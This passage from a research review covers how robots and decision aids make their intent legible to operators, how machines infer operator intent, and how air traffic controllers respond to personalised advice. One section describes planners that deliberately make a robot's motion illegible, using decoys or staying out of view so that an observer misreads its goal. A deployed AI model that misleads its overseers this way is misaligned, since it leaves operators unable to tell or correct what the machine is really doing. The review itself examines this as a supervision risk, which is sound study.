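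Explicability is close to what this report calls predictability. Sreedharan and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how few ways remain to complete a plan once the observer knows the goal and has seen the first steps. For example, a robot may be able to reach a room by several equally short routes. Any of them would look sensible, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. If its first step rules out all but one, she can foresee the rest. An operator who has to keep clear of the robot needs to know its route as well as its destination.

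Explicable plans are harder to compute than predictable movements because they require more information about the observer. Designers can often assume that people expect a reaching arm to follow a roughly straight path. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that plans have no such default, so the robot may have to learn what people expect. When the observer wouldn't expect the best plan, the robot can choose a worse plan that the observer would expect, or explain the better one.

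Legible plans can take more effort to carry out. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes a robot searching a building for survivors while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot has told her its destination, and it chooses a route that keeps confirming it. The most legible route avoids heading towards other rooms, even though this takes the robot over obstacles that don't appear on her map.

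Their method uses ordinary planning software to generate up to 200 different plans for the same goal, estimates how an observer would interpret each one, and picks the plan with the highest legibility score after subtracting a penalty for length. They tested it on nine standard sets of planning problems with a simulated observer. Without the penalty, the chosen plans were on average 54% more legible than the shortest ones but about twice as long. In a block-stacking task they were about six times as long, because the robot could add repetitive steps that made its goal more obvious. With a strong penalty, the plans were no longer than the shortest ones, but the gain in legibility almost disappeared. Designers of a rescue robot would have to decide for themselves how many minutes of delay a clearer route is worth.

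### Clutter and blocked views

Most experiments on legible motion use a few neatly spaced objects and an observer who can see everything. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) asked 40 people to watch real robot arms reach for objects on a table, with either 5 objects in a row or 20 in a jumble. When the robot paused partway, participants ranked the objects they thought it was reaching for. Their guesses were much further from the correct object on the cluttered table, whichever of two motion planners controlled the arm.

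The planners performed about equally well with 5 objects, but with 20 the one designed for clutter did better. A test on a tidy table would not have shown this difference. Many participants asked for smoother or straighter movements, and some found the pauses confusing. The pauses were part of the experiment, so the movements may be easier to read in normal use.

Observers may also be unable to see the whole movement. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) simulated an observer with a partial view. The path that was most legible to someone with a full view curved out of this observer's sight. Its legibility, calculated from what this observer could see, was 0.333, compared with 0.440 for a straight line. A path planned for the partial view scored 0.452, barely better than the straight line, because staying in view meant moving towards the wrong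 goals. Exaggerating a movement without considering where the operator is standing can therefore make it less legible than not exaggerating it at all.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) offers a more general framework for such cases. The machine continually estimates what the observer believes, based only on what she could see, and chooses actions that bring this belief closer to the truth. Unlike most earlier models, this one allows the machine's goal to change partway through a task. It also scores predictability at every step, using the probability that a rational observer would guess the next action wrongly. The framework assumes that the machine knows what the observer has seen. This is reasonable if her only view is a known camera feed, but much less so if she is walking around a factory or looking at another screen.

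### Does it help people work with robots?

Some evidence suggests that legible movement helps people who share a task with a robot. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task. The results suggest that both can improve performance and make the collaboration more fluent, and that people report more trust or comfort. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that users put in 27% less effort when a robot's movements showed which goal it had inferred they wanted, a problem the next section covers.

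A collaborator needs to know which object the robot is reaching for so that she can do her own part, whereas a supervisor has to decide whether the robot is about to make a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied supervision with 60 people. Each person watched a real robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm and redirect it. The arm moved in a legible, predictable or deliberately misleading way, and was set to succeed in either 75% or 25% of its attempts.

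Wang and colleagues expected people to catch errors earlier and more accurately when the robot's movements were legible, but they found no evidence of either. The robot's competence mattered more. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections with the poor robot and only 3% with the good one. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the good robot (10%, compared with 2% for the poor one). The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

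The study had only ten people in each combination of conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from legibility. The task may also have hidden a benefit, because in half of the planned failures the arm was going to put the shape down near the correct hole instead of in a wrong one. Exaggerated movement helps people tell apart goals that are well separated, but it probably does little to distinguish a hole from a spot just beside it. Still, this experiment is the closest to an operator's job, and its results give designers no reason to assume that legible movement will make operators better supervisors.

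The benefit may also depend on which intention the robot shows. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studied people meeting a robot in a hallway. Some versions of the robot moved in a way that showed its destination, and others showed which side it would pass on. The researchers expected the passing side to be more useful, which is plausible because someone walking towards a robot first needs to know how to avoid it. The study also considered distraction, which designers of industrial systems need to take into account because an operator who is looking elsewhere won't see a machine's movement.

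### Hiding intent with the same mathematics

A robot that can calculate what an observer will infer can also mislead her. If the hand in the worked example first moves one unit left instead of right, the observer assigns a 77% probability to the wrong object, and the robot can turn towards its real goal later. Yammanuru and colleagues define illegibility as one minus the legibility score. Their planner can head for a decoy or stay out of sight, and it can try to inform one observer while deceiving another. They have military operations and games in mind, where hiding a goal from an opponent is legitimate.

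An operator can't be sure that a clear movement shows the robot's true goal. The legibility score measures how strongly she believes in that goal, but only the robot's planner has access to it during the movement. A decoy movement can look just as purposeful to her as a legible one. Yammanuru and colleagues model an observer who doesn't learn, though they note that real observers may learn to recognise a trick that a robot repeats. In a factory or hospital, the more likely danger is that the designers mistakenly give the robot the wrong list of goals or a wrong idea of what the operator expects. The robot would then exaggerate its movements to rule out goals that she had never considered, and she might see only a detour with no apparent purpose.

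## How can a machine work out what its operator intends?

A machine can infer its operator's intent from what she does, or she can tell it what she intends. Inference saves her the effort of explaining, but the machine may guess wrong. Stating her intent is more reliable, but it takes time, and if she does it in advance she has to foresee what she will want.

### Inferring a goal from a joystick

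Some people with motor impairments use a joystick to steer a robot arm that picks things up or feeds them. Steering every movement is tiring, so in shared control (also called shared autonomy) the robot estimates which object the person wants and adds its own movement to hers. This is the reverse of an observer guessing a robot's goal, and it uses the same Bayes' rule. The robot keeps a probability for each object. Whenever she moves the joystick, it updates them all:

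new P(goal) ∝ P(movement | goal) × old P(goal)

*Legible Shared Autonomy* calculates P(movement | goal) by assuming that people prefer movements that bring the arm closer to their goal with little effort. It treats better movements as exponentially more likely but allows for people sometimes making poor ones.

Suppose a tissue is on the left of a table and a cup is on the right, and the robot starts by assigning each a 50% chance of being what the operator wants. The operator pushes the joystick slightly left. The robot's model gives this push a probability of 0.6 if she wants the tissue and 0.3 if she wants the cup. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.15, so the tissue's new probability is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.15), or 67%. A second push like this raises it to 80%, and a third to 89%.

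The robot then blends the two commands, where s is the operator's share of control:

movement = s × operator's command + (1 − s) × robot's command

In the experiments on legible shared autonomy, the operator's share of control, s, started at 60% and could fall to 20%. It fell only when the robot was more than 60% sure of the goal and the arm was fairly close to it. For example, if the robot were 80% sure and the arm were midway through the range of distances over which s changes, s would be 50%. If the operator lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, so she can leave it to finish the job.

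### When the robot is confidently wrong

Now suppose she wants the cup, but the robot has calculated a 95% probability that she wants the tissue, perhaps because she first steered left to avoid a glass. The arm is right beside the tissue, the cup is just as close on the other side, and she pushes the joystick as far as it will go towards the cup. The table uses the same blending rule and settings. One correction is the amount of pushing that halves the odds in favour of the tissue.

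| Corrections so far | Robot's probability for the tissue | Operator's share of control | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 25% | Moves towards the tissue at 50% of full speed |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | Moves towards the tissue at 41% |
| 2 | 83% | 37% | Moves towards the tissue at 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | Almost stops |
| 4 | 54% | 60% | Moves towards the cup at 20% |
| 5 | 37% | 57% | Moves towards the cup at full speed |

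At first the arm goes the wrong way even though she is pushing as hard as she can. The robot updates its estimate 30 times a second, so the arm could change direction in a moment if the model treats her pushes as strong evidence, but it would take much longer if the evidence is treated as weak.

Letting go of the joystick would be worse, because the robot treats this as permission to finish and would head for the tissue at full speed. Many people would let go if the arm did something strange, and this natural reaction would have the opposite of its intended effect, as at Nagoya.

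Corrections may not help if the operator wants something that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals, such as a spoon behind the tissue. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the robot can become almost certain she wants the tissue just because the cup fits her movements even less well. Designers can reduce this risk by adding a "none of these" option and having the robot hold back when that option becomes likely.

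### Showing the operator what the robot has inferred

The operator in this example can't see the robot's probabilities, and when it reaches directly for a target, she may not be able to tell which one until late in the movement, so she has to keep steering in case it has guessed wrong.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a robot that moves in a way that shows which object it has inferred the operator wants. For each of many possible movements, the robot estimates how likely a person would be to move that way when reaching for that object, and compares this with the likelihood for the most easily confused alternative. It then chooses a movement that scores well on both this comparison and progress towards the inferred object. A setting controls how much the comparison counts, and at zero the system is ordinary shared control.

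Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets close together on the far side of the screen. Halfway through each attempt, the researchers paused the simulation and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary shared control, people answered correctly 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With legible movement, they were right 96% of the time at a medium setting and 99% at a high one. According to the paper, their joystick effort fell by 47%.

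Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. The saving in effort was smaller here (the 27% mentioned earlier), and each reach took about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra time seems worthwhile for someone who finds the joystick tiring, but perhaps not for a factory. In the simulation, people found the high legibility setting more intuitive than the medium one but rated collaboration about the same, and some thought the robot was too assertive.

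The experiments did not test what happens when the robot is confidently wrong. The paper acknowledges that legible, forceful assistance could make a wrong guess more obvious and harder to ignore. An obvious mistake helps only if the operator can still correct it, and this system gives her the least control when the robot is most confident. Designers could instead have the robot show its guess clearly but leave her share of control at 60% until she lets it take over.

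### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In these systems, the robot interprets the operator's movements as attempts to reach an object. But an operator who knows that the robot is learning from her might act differently to teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues included this possibility in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour that earns the most of it. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own could end up with the wrong goal. For example, after watching someone make her morning coffee, it should learn to make coffee for her, not to get coffee for itself.

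The cooperative version is a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to make it clear.

In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that a staple is worth 0.52 to her and a paperclip 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. If she did the same with the robot, it would infer that she wants staples and make 90 more, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but if the robot correctly interprets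 this as a signal to make 50 of each, the total rises to 51.

Her best choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she chooses. This is a problem in safety-critical work. A robot that expects to be taught could misread an operator who is just trying to get through an emergency. The theory also assumes that she knows exactly what she wants, and that the robot's list of possible rewards includes it. So the game is better as a definition of what a helpful machine should aim for than as a design for a cockpit. (The off-switch game, a later variation, asks when such a robot would let a person switch it off.)

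### Stating intent in advance

When NASA researchers studied whether airliners could fly with one pilot on board and help from the ground, they chose to rely on inference as little as possible. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes how the work developed. In the first experiment, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and in separate places. When the pilots couldn't see each other, they had trouble inferring each other's actions and became less sure who was controlling the aircraft and whether the other had entered a new altitude.

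In a later simulation, ground staff used a program that recommended airports for aircraft that had to divert. One participant couldn't tell whether the program was prioritising weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement. Operators could adjust the weight the program gave to various factors, but this is hard to do well without knowing what it is prioritising.

Battiste and colleagues based their solution on crew resource management, in which colleagues with different information discuss their goals openly and one person takes responsibility for the decision. They therefore call for explicit discussion of goals instead of intent inference. Shively, Brandt and colleagues are blunter, writing "NOT intent inferencing" in their slide presentation *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*.

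One argument for having operators tell the machine what they want is that a machine that acts on a guess may change its behaviour without the operator realising, which is how mode confusion starts. In their paper on crew resource management, Shively and colleagues consider automation that senses when a pilot is overloaded and takes over some of her tasks. She would need to know about the change, but an alert might distract her when she is busiest. If she requests the change herself, with a button or a spoken command, she already knows about it and can choose when it happens.

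The main tool for stating intent is a play, a named package of goals, procedures and responsibilities the operator can call up quickly, like a play in team sports. In the NASA ground station, an operator whose aircraft had a seriously ill passenger could select "Medical Emergency". The diversion program then gave extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time, and a checklist showed how tasks were divided between the operator and the machine. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues) describes a case in which the program recommended Cheyenne over Denver because Denver's trauma centre was further from the airport, although Denver was closer to the aircraft. An operator who cared more about arrival time could change the weights and get a new list.

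Working agreements are similar packages that can also set conditions. In an example from Shively and colleagues, the automation may follow a route by itself but must check with the operator if it detects a hazard. Another agreement might let it make small course changes, or stop it from proposing a new route unless the saving is large enough. The crew and automation could set these terms in a preflight briefing that also covers alternate airports and any particular concerns. Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose extending the approach beyond aviation to photography and car navigation. For example, a driver could decide before leaving home how many minutes a detour through side streets would have to save.

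### How the ground station performed

Brandt and colleagues tested the ground station with four airline dispatchers and two pilots. Each monitored up to 30 simulated aircraft in two 50-minute sessions and had to divert about six of them per session. One session used the full system, with 13 plays, electronic checklists, and weights that participants could see and change. In the other, they could still call plays but had paper checklists and could not see or change the weights.

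All six preferred the full system. They were also more confident that they had chosen suitable airports (7.8 versus 6.3 on a nine-point scale). Most of the other differences between the sessions were not statistically significant, as expected with six people. The participants were still reluctant to follow the program without hesitation.

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues found that workload ratings were lower with the full system, but each change of flight plan took an average of 101 seconds, compared with 64 seconds without it. Participants also looked at the diversion program for about twice as long. The extra time may have led to better decisions, but the study did not establish this, and a 37-second delay matters in an emergency such as an aircraft fire.

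When there was a fire in a lavatory, five of the six participants changed the weight for distance, while no more than two did so in any other emergency. This suggests that the preset weights for a fire did not match what most of them wanted. A play is also a designer's guess about intent, made long before the emergency, but here the operator could see and correct it.

The simulation compares a diversion program that shows its priorities with one that doesn't. Because participants could call plays in both sessions, it does not show whether stating intent works better than having the machine infer it. Battiste and colleagues also report that 12 airline pilots used similar tools in a flight simulator and said the tools made diversion decisions easier and reduced workload.

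### When the plan no longer fits

Stated intentions can go out of date. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023), which deals with helicopter crews who work with unmanned aircraft, notes that many assistants depend on a plan set in advance and can't help once that plan no longer fits the situation. It proposes an assistant that infers the pilot's current intent by working out which plans would make sense for different goals. This approach is reasonable, but the assistant still needs the right set of goals to consider.

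Interviews published in 2023 show how difficult this can be. Researchers asked four Swedish fighter pilots, a ground operator and two specialists in unmanned aircraft to imagine a reconnaissance mission around 2040, in which a fighter pilot leads an unmanned aircraft, the "synthetic wingman", that searches an area for hostile vessels. The interviews covered a planned handover of the wingman from a ground operator to the pilot, and an unexpected loss of the data link between the two aircraft.

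The interviewees largely agreed about the handover, regarding it as critical to safety and expecting everyone to follow the flight plans and a standard procedure. But they had three different intentions if the link was lost and they couldn't restore it. Three pilots and the ground operator saw the loss as an acceptable risk. They would continue the mission as long as the wingman seemed to be following its search plan, and the pilots would track it by radar. The two specialists were worried about people on the ground, so they wanted the wingman to abort and land or crash at a designated site. The fourth pilot was worried about the information on board and would consider destroying the wingman.

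All of them had the same goals of completing the mission, keeping people safe and protecting information. They differed in how they framed the situation, meaning what kind of problem they took it to be, and so in which goal they put first. A wingman given only this list of goals could not tell whether its pilot wanted it to keep searching, go home or stay away from her missiles. Her movements might not reveal her intention in time, and the wingman couldn't ask her with the link down.

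Seven interviews can't show how common each view is, and people may act differently in a real emergency. But the agreement about the handover suggests that standard procedures make intent much easier to predict. The researchers suggest that pilots tell the wingman their priorities before the mission, to give it a stable basis for its inferences. The wingman could also compare the pilot's behaviour with the agreed plan and look for signs that her intent has changed.

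### When to infer and when to ask

The shared-control experiments tested only inference and the NASA simulations tested only stated intent, so neither shows which is better. The choice depends on the task. Inference suits a robot arm because there are few possible goals, the operator gives constant evidence of what she wants, and she can usually reverse a mistake. Asking her to confirm every reach would defeat the purpose of helping her. Stated intent suits diverting an airliner because the pilot's movements reveal little about how she weighs fuel against medical care, and a wrong choice has serious consequences.

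A machine that can do both needs a rule for when to ask. In the simplest version, it asks if the expected cost of a wrong guess is greater than the cost of the question:

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose a robot arm is 90% sure which object its operator wants, reaching for the wrong one wastes 10 seconds, and asking takes 3 seconds. The expected loss from guessing is 1 second, so the robot shouldn't ask. If a flight-diversion program is also 90% sure of its best guess, but the wrong airport would delay a patient's treatment by half an hour, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so the program should ask a ten-second question.

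This rule's weakness is that it relies on p. A machine that is confidently wrong will rarely ask, though that is when a question would help most. Designers should therefore require the operator's confirmation for any action she can't reverse, however confident the machine is. If she may be out of contact during the mission, as with the wingman, they need to get her answer before it starts.

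## Should a machine solve problems the way its operator would?

A machine can have the right goal and still pursue it in a way that its operator wouldn't. Strategic conformance is meant to prevent such mismatches between air traffic controllers and their decision aids. A group of European researchers tested this idea in a series of experiments with working controllers. The controllers often accepted advice more readily when it matched their own solutions, but the researchers found it surprisingly hard to establish what those solutions were.

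### Replaying controllers' own solutions

When the MUFASA project began, the researchers couldn't build a program that imitated a particular controller, so they faked one. In the experiment, which Westin describes in detail, sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland first worked by hand through two-minute simulator scenarios, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft. Two weeks later they repeated the scenarios with what they took to be a computer program that proposed solutions. Half of its proposals replayed the controller's own solution to that conflict, and half were a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the exit points to disguise the traffic, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised the replays.

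The controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average instead of 5.9. The display and the supposed source were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that matching the controller's own solution made a difference.

Faster answers don't necessarily mean better checking. Controllers accepted 75% of all advice in heavy traffic but only 57% in light traffic, and Westin suggests that they didn't fully evaluate it under time pressure. Controllers who see a familiar solution may also check it less, or they may check it more efficiently. The experiment can't show which, because all the advice was safe and the researchers had told the controllers that it would always solve the conflict.

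The most surprising result was that controllers rejected their own solutions about a quarter of the time. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports 61 rejections out of 256, or 23.8%. Westin's thesis reports 64, or 25%, which fits its total of 337 accepted proposals out of 512.

### Why did controllers disagree with themselves?

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three explanations. Controllers might be inconsistent or biased against advice from a machine, or the display might not have given them enough information. The 14 participants, all from Sweden, were five experienced controllers and nine trainees.

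To test consistency, the researchers had each participant solve the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Participants looked more consistent when their solutions were classified broadly. Seven consistently turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four consistently turned it in front, and three did each twice. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Participants were also poor at describing their own habits, so designers can't learn a controller's style just by asking. Seven participants consistently made aircraft A pass behind aircraft B, yet in the questionnaire nobody named this as their preference, and four named the opposite.

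Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three explanations. If a controller solves a conflict in two different ways, she may well reject whichever one the researchers recorded. But the study didn't show that the least consistent people rejected more of their own solutions. Learning could also have contributed to the rejections in MUFASA, since the controllers always solved the conflicts by hand first and may have thought of a better solution by the time they saw the replay.

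The test for bias against machines used only the five experienced controllers. They saw some advice labelled as a controller's and some labelled as automation's. They accepted 19 of 20 proposals, which left almost no room for a difference in acceptance between the two labels. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, they rated the solutions labelled as a controller's as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical.

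The nine trainees compared two displays, one of which showed more fully how other traffic limited an aircraft's options. They found the fuller display easier to understand but accepted no more advice with it. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 that did not (66.7%). This difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence of a partial replication of MUFASA.

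### Personal, group and optimised advice

MUFASA could only replay solutions to conflicts that a controller had already solved, but a real aid has to advise on new ones. MAHALO, the project behind the grid from "stupid AI" to "perfect AI", therefore tried to train models of how controllers work. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested these models with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two controllers from the analysis because of errors in their data.

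Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that proposed a change of heading for each conflict, which they could accept or alter. Personal advice was based on the controller's own habits, group advice was based on those of the participants as a whole, and optimised advice was chosen for safety and little deviation from the route, regardless of habits. The advice came with one of the three levels of explanation mentioned earlier: the bare heading, the heading with a diagram, or the heading with a diagram and text. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and explanation for each of two conflicts.

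The personal models were the weak point. The group models learned from 720 recorded solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, but each controller had solved each scenario only six times. This was too little data for a stable machine-learning model, so the researchers built the personal models by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions. A few controllers were very consistent, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the pair, so the "personal" advice was the researchers' best estimate of a person's style.

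The results differed by site and by conflict.

| Site and angle between the aircraft | Controllers agreed more with | Controllers agreed less with |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised advice | Personal and group advice |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised advice | Group advice |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group advice | Optimised advice |

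The official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, reports that personalisation had an effect "but not in a uniform direction". This is partly because "optimised" meant different things at the two sites. In Italy, the optimised advice came early and recommended a small turn intended to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it came more than a minute later and was intended to keep them about 10.5 nautical miles apart.

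In the Italian result for the 68° conflict, controllers preferred the optimised advice to the "personal" advice, which was meant to match their own style. But they also rated the optimised advice as more similar to what they would have done. It seems that the personal models had failed to capture their style and the optimised model had come closer by accident. The result is better evidence about the difficulty of modelling a controller than about whether conformance is useful.

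### Why explanation didn't increase agreement

Controllers' preferred separation distance explained much of their response to optimised advice. The minimum in en-route airspace is 5 nautical miles, but many controllers prefer a larger margin. Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual separation was to the distance the optimised advice aimed for. When Italian controllers saw the full explanation for the 134° conflict, the typical controller in the closer half left the advised distance unchanged, while the typical change in the other half was 2.6 miles. The corresponding changes in Sweden were about 1 mile and 3.2 miles.

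This finding is plausible but tentative. The researchers decided on the split after noticing a pattern in the data, and each half had only seven or nine people. If they compared the halves on all seven measures in every condition, they made 84 comparisons. They report 11 significant differences, where chance alone would produce about four, and one of the 11 was in the opposite direction.

Separation distance also helps make sense of MAHALO's finding on explanation. The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation, but they found no overall effect, and the data leaned slightly in the opposite direction. The likely reason is that the fuller explanations made the intended distance clearer. A controller who prefers 6 miles might accept a heading without noticing that it will leave 10 miles between the aircraft. If the explanation states the distance, she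 can see that she disagrees and change the heading. Among controllers whose preferences were close to the advice, more explanation left agreement unchanged or raised it.

Westin and colleagues reasonably conclude that an explanation should help the operator decide whether advice is suitable, even if she then rejects it. But in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) place the greatest benefits in the "confusing AI" box of the grid, where the advice is right but the reasons are unclear, and argue that a system doing the right thing doesn't need transparency. That argument doesn't follow from the experiment, which measured acceptance, ratings, workload and response times, but not whether controllers noticed bad advice. Part of an operator's job is to find out whether the system is doing the right thing, which she can't know beforehand.

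Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers for *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* and also found less demand for explanation when the advice matched the controller's own assessment. But all eight wanted an explanation when they had to write a report on what they had done. A controller who accepts matching advice without asking for a reason may therefore still need one for a later report.

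### The case for matching the operator

Conflicts between aircraft often have no single best solution, and the controller has to carry out the chosen one while handling her other traffic, so it makes sense to judge a solution partly by how much work it gives her. If an aid's solution saves half a mile of flying but forces her to watch two aircraft for several more minutes, it may not be better.

Advice also takes work to use. CORDIS points out that a controller with an aid must still devise a solution, and must also read the advice and compare it with her own plan. If she then rejects the advice, it has taken up her time without helping. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because they didn't match the controllers' own strategy.

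A familiar style might also make faults easier to spot. Westin lists this among the arguments that two earlier researchers, Kirwan and Flynn, considered for basing a decision aid on controllers' own strategies. If the aid normally turns aircraft behind each other, as its operator does, a proposal to turn one in front of another will stand out. This could help the operator catch a software failure that produces strange advice, but not an error that resembles what she would have done herself.

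### The value of a second opinion

Suppose a controller overlooks a problem with her plan in one conflict out of 100, and her automated aid also makes a mistake in one out of 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same conflict only once in 10,000. When she is wrong, the aid will be right 99% of the time, which gives her a chance to notice her mistake. An aid that copied her perfectly would make all of her mistakes, and its agreement would reassure her each time. Real aids fall somewhere in between, but the more closely an aid imitates her, the less informative its agreement is.

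Imitation also rules out better solutions. If a controller habitually keeps aircraft 10 miles apart where 7 would be ample, an aid tailored to that controller will keep sending aircraft on longer detours than they need. Kirwan and Flynn recorded the blunt objection that automation based on controllers' strategies has no advantage over the controllers.

Personalised advice can also change the habits it is supposed to match. MAHALO always advised a single turn by one aircraft, so its advice could never match the habits of controllers who like to turn both aircraft slightly. CORDIS warns that such advice may push an operator towards a particular way of solving the problem. An aid trained on the solutions the operator accepted could then treat the effects of its own advice as the operator's preferences.

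Controllers often work in pairs and hand over their traffic at the end of a shift, and the colleague who takes over has to understand what is already under way. Westin acknowledges that training in such jobs deliberately harmonises working styles, and that personalised aids could work against this. He also raises the ethical concern that personalisation can increase trust without making the system more reliable.

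Several experiments have measured whether controllers accept advice that matches how they would solve the problem themselves, but none of those described here tested whether controllers would notice when such advice was unsafe. That would be the most useful next experiment, because the danger of matching advice is that operators may accept it when they should reject it.

### Recent work on personalised advice

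*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers and concludes that personalisation tends to increase acceptance. Most of its evidence on acceptance comes from MUFASA, the follow-up and MAHALO, so it provides less independent support than it seems to. The survey notes that few researchers have considered whether advice designed for high acceptance might lead controllers to trust it too much.

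Researchers have made more progress on building personal models that work. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, recorded eight controllers resolving conflicts in a simulation of Singapore's airspace. He trained models to predict which aircraft a controller would turn, when and by how much. Even after he added random noise to the data, the models correctly predicted the aircraft more than 92% of the time, and their predicted headings were off by about 5 degrees on average. In a later test, controllers chose solutions that matched their own strategy in over 70% of scenarios.

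Such models need a lot of data. According to the survey, Guleria and his colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts to model two controllers, and those models predicted only changes of heading. Other studies in the survey found that many controllers prefer to change an aircraft's altitude. One of the two controllers, who was very consistent, accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to his or her own. The second, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the first controller's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two controllers are too few to generalize from, but if less experienced controllers are generally more open to other solutions, an aid that copied their own solutions would miss a chance to teach them.

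*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a program that chooses from a library of strategies based on consultations with experts. It displays its classification of the conflict, its chosen strategy and the exact manoeuvres. The paper proposes asking controllers to criticise these plans, so that researchers can record where experts would rank the strategies differently and why. Controllers in MUFASA and MAHALO mostly judged finished solutions, so researchers had to guess at the strategy behind a rejection. Mallard's format could let a controller say that she agrees with the strategy but wants a wider margin.

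### How much should the machine conform?

A machine can balance the operator's habits against efficiency. The survey describes an experiment in which an aid scored each possible solution for efficiency and for similarity to the controller's habits, then recommended the one with the best weighted total. Controllers liked this balanced advice almost as much as advice that followed their habits, and more than advice that only minimised travel time. If this result holds in larger studies, designers could gain some efficiency with little loss of acceptance.

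As a simpler compromise, Westin and colleagues suggest that MAHALO's successors optimise but let controllers adjust a few settings. Separation distance is the obvious candidate. A controller could ask for at least 8 miles, and the aid would look for the most efficient solution that provides it. This seems better than inferring her whole style from past decisions, because she can see and change the setting, and the aid doesn't copy her oversights. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* likewise recommends that future systems optimise first, accommodate individual preferences where feasible, and explain any solution that goes against them.

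The same guidelines also recommend that an aid give its advice before the operator has decided what to do, which saves her the most work. But early advice may influence her judgement, and then she no longer provides an independent check on the machine. When there is time, an aid meant as a second opinion could wait until she has entered her own solution and alert her only if it finds a problem.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn propose changing the degree of conformance over time. A new aid would at first closely match the controller's own solutions, then gradually move towards better ones as she came to trust it, training her to use them. This might make an unfamiliar system easier to introduce, but it would get her to accept the new advice by relying on trust she formed when the aid followed different rules. Unless the designers told her about each change, her mental model of the aid would be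 out of date.

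## Does explaining the machine's reasoning help the operator?

An aid that solves problems differently from its operator can still explain its recommendations. In experiments, explanations often make people more willing to accept good advice, but there is much less evidence that they help people reject bad advice. Explanations should in principle help with both, because an operator who knows the reason for a recommendation can judge whether that reason is sound.

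### What can a machine disclose?

Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance aid recommends turning 15 degrees to port. It can show its current action (tracking a tanker and recommending the turn), its reasons (a turn to starboard would bring the ships closer together) and the predicted outcome (the ships will pass 900 metres apart). It can also show its confidence, say 70%, and its known weaknesses, such as a tendency to make errors with ships that are already turning. The officer can learn about a weakness before her watch begins, because it applies to many decisions. The other information changes with each recommendation, so she has to take it in while she is busy.

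Designers often organise this information with the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, describe its three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's purpose and intentions, level 2 the reasoning behind its advice, and level 3 the outcome it projects if the operator follows the advice. These roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection.

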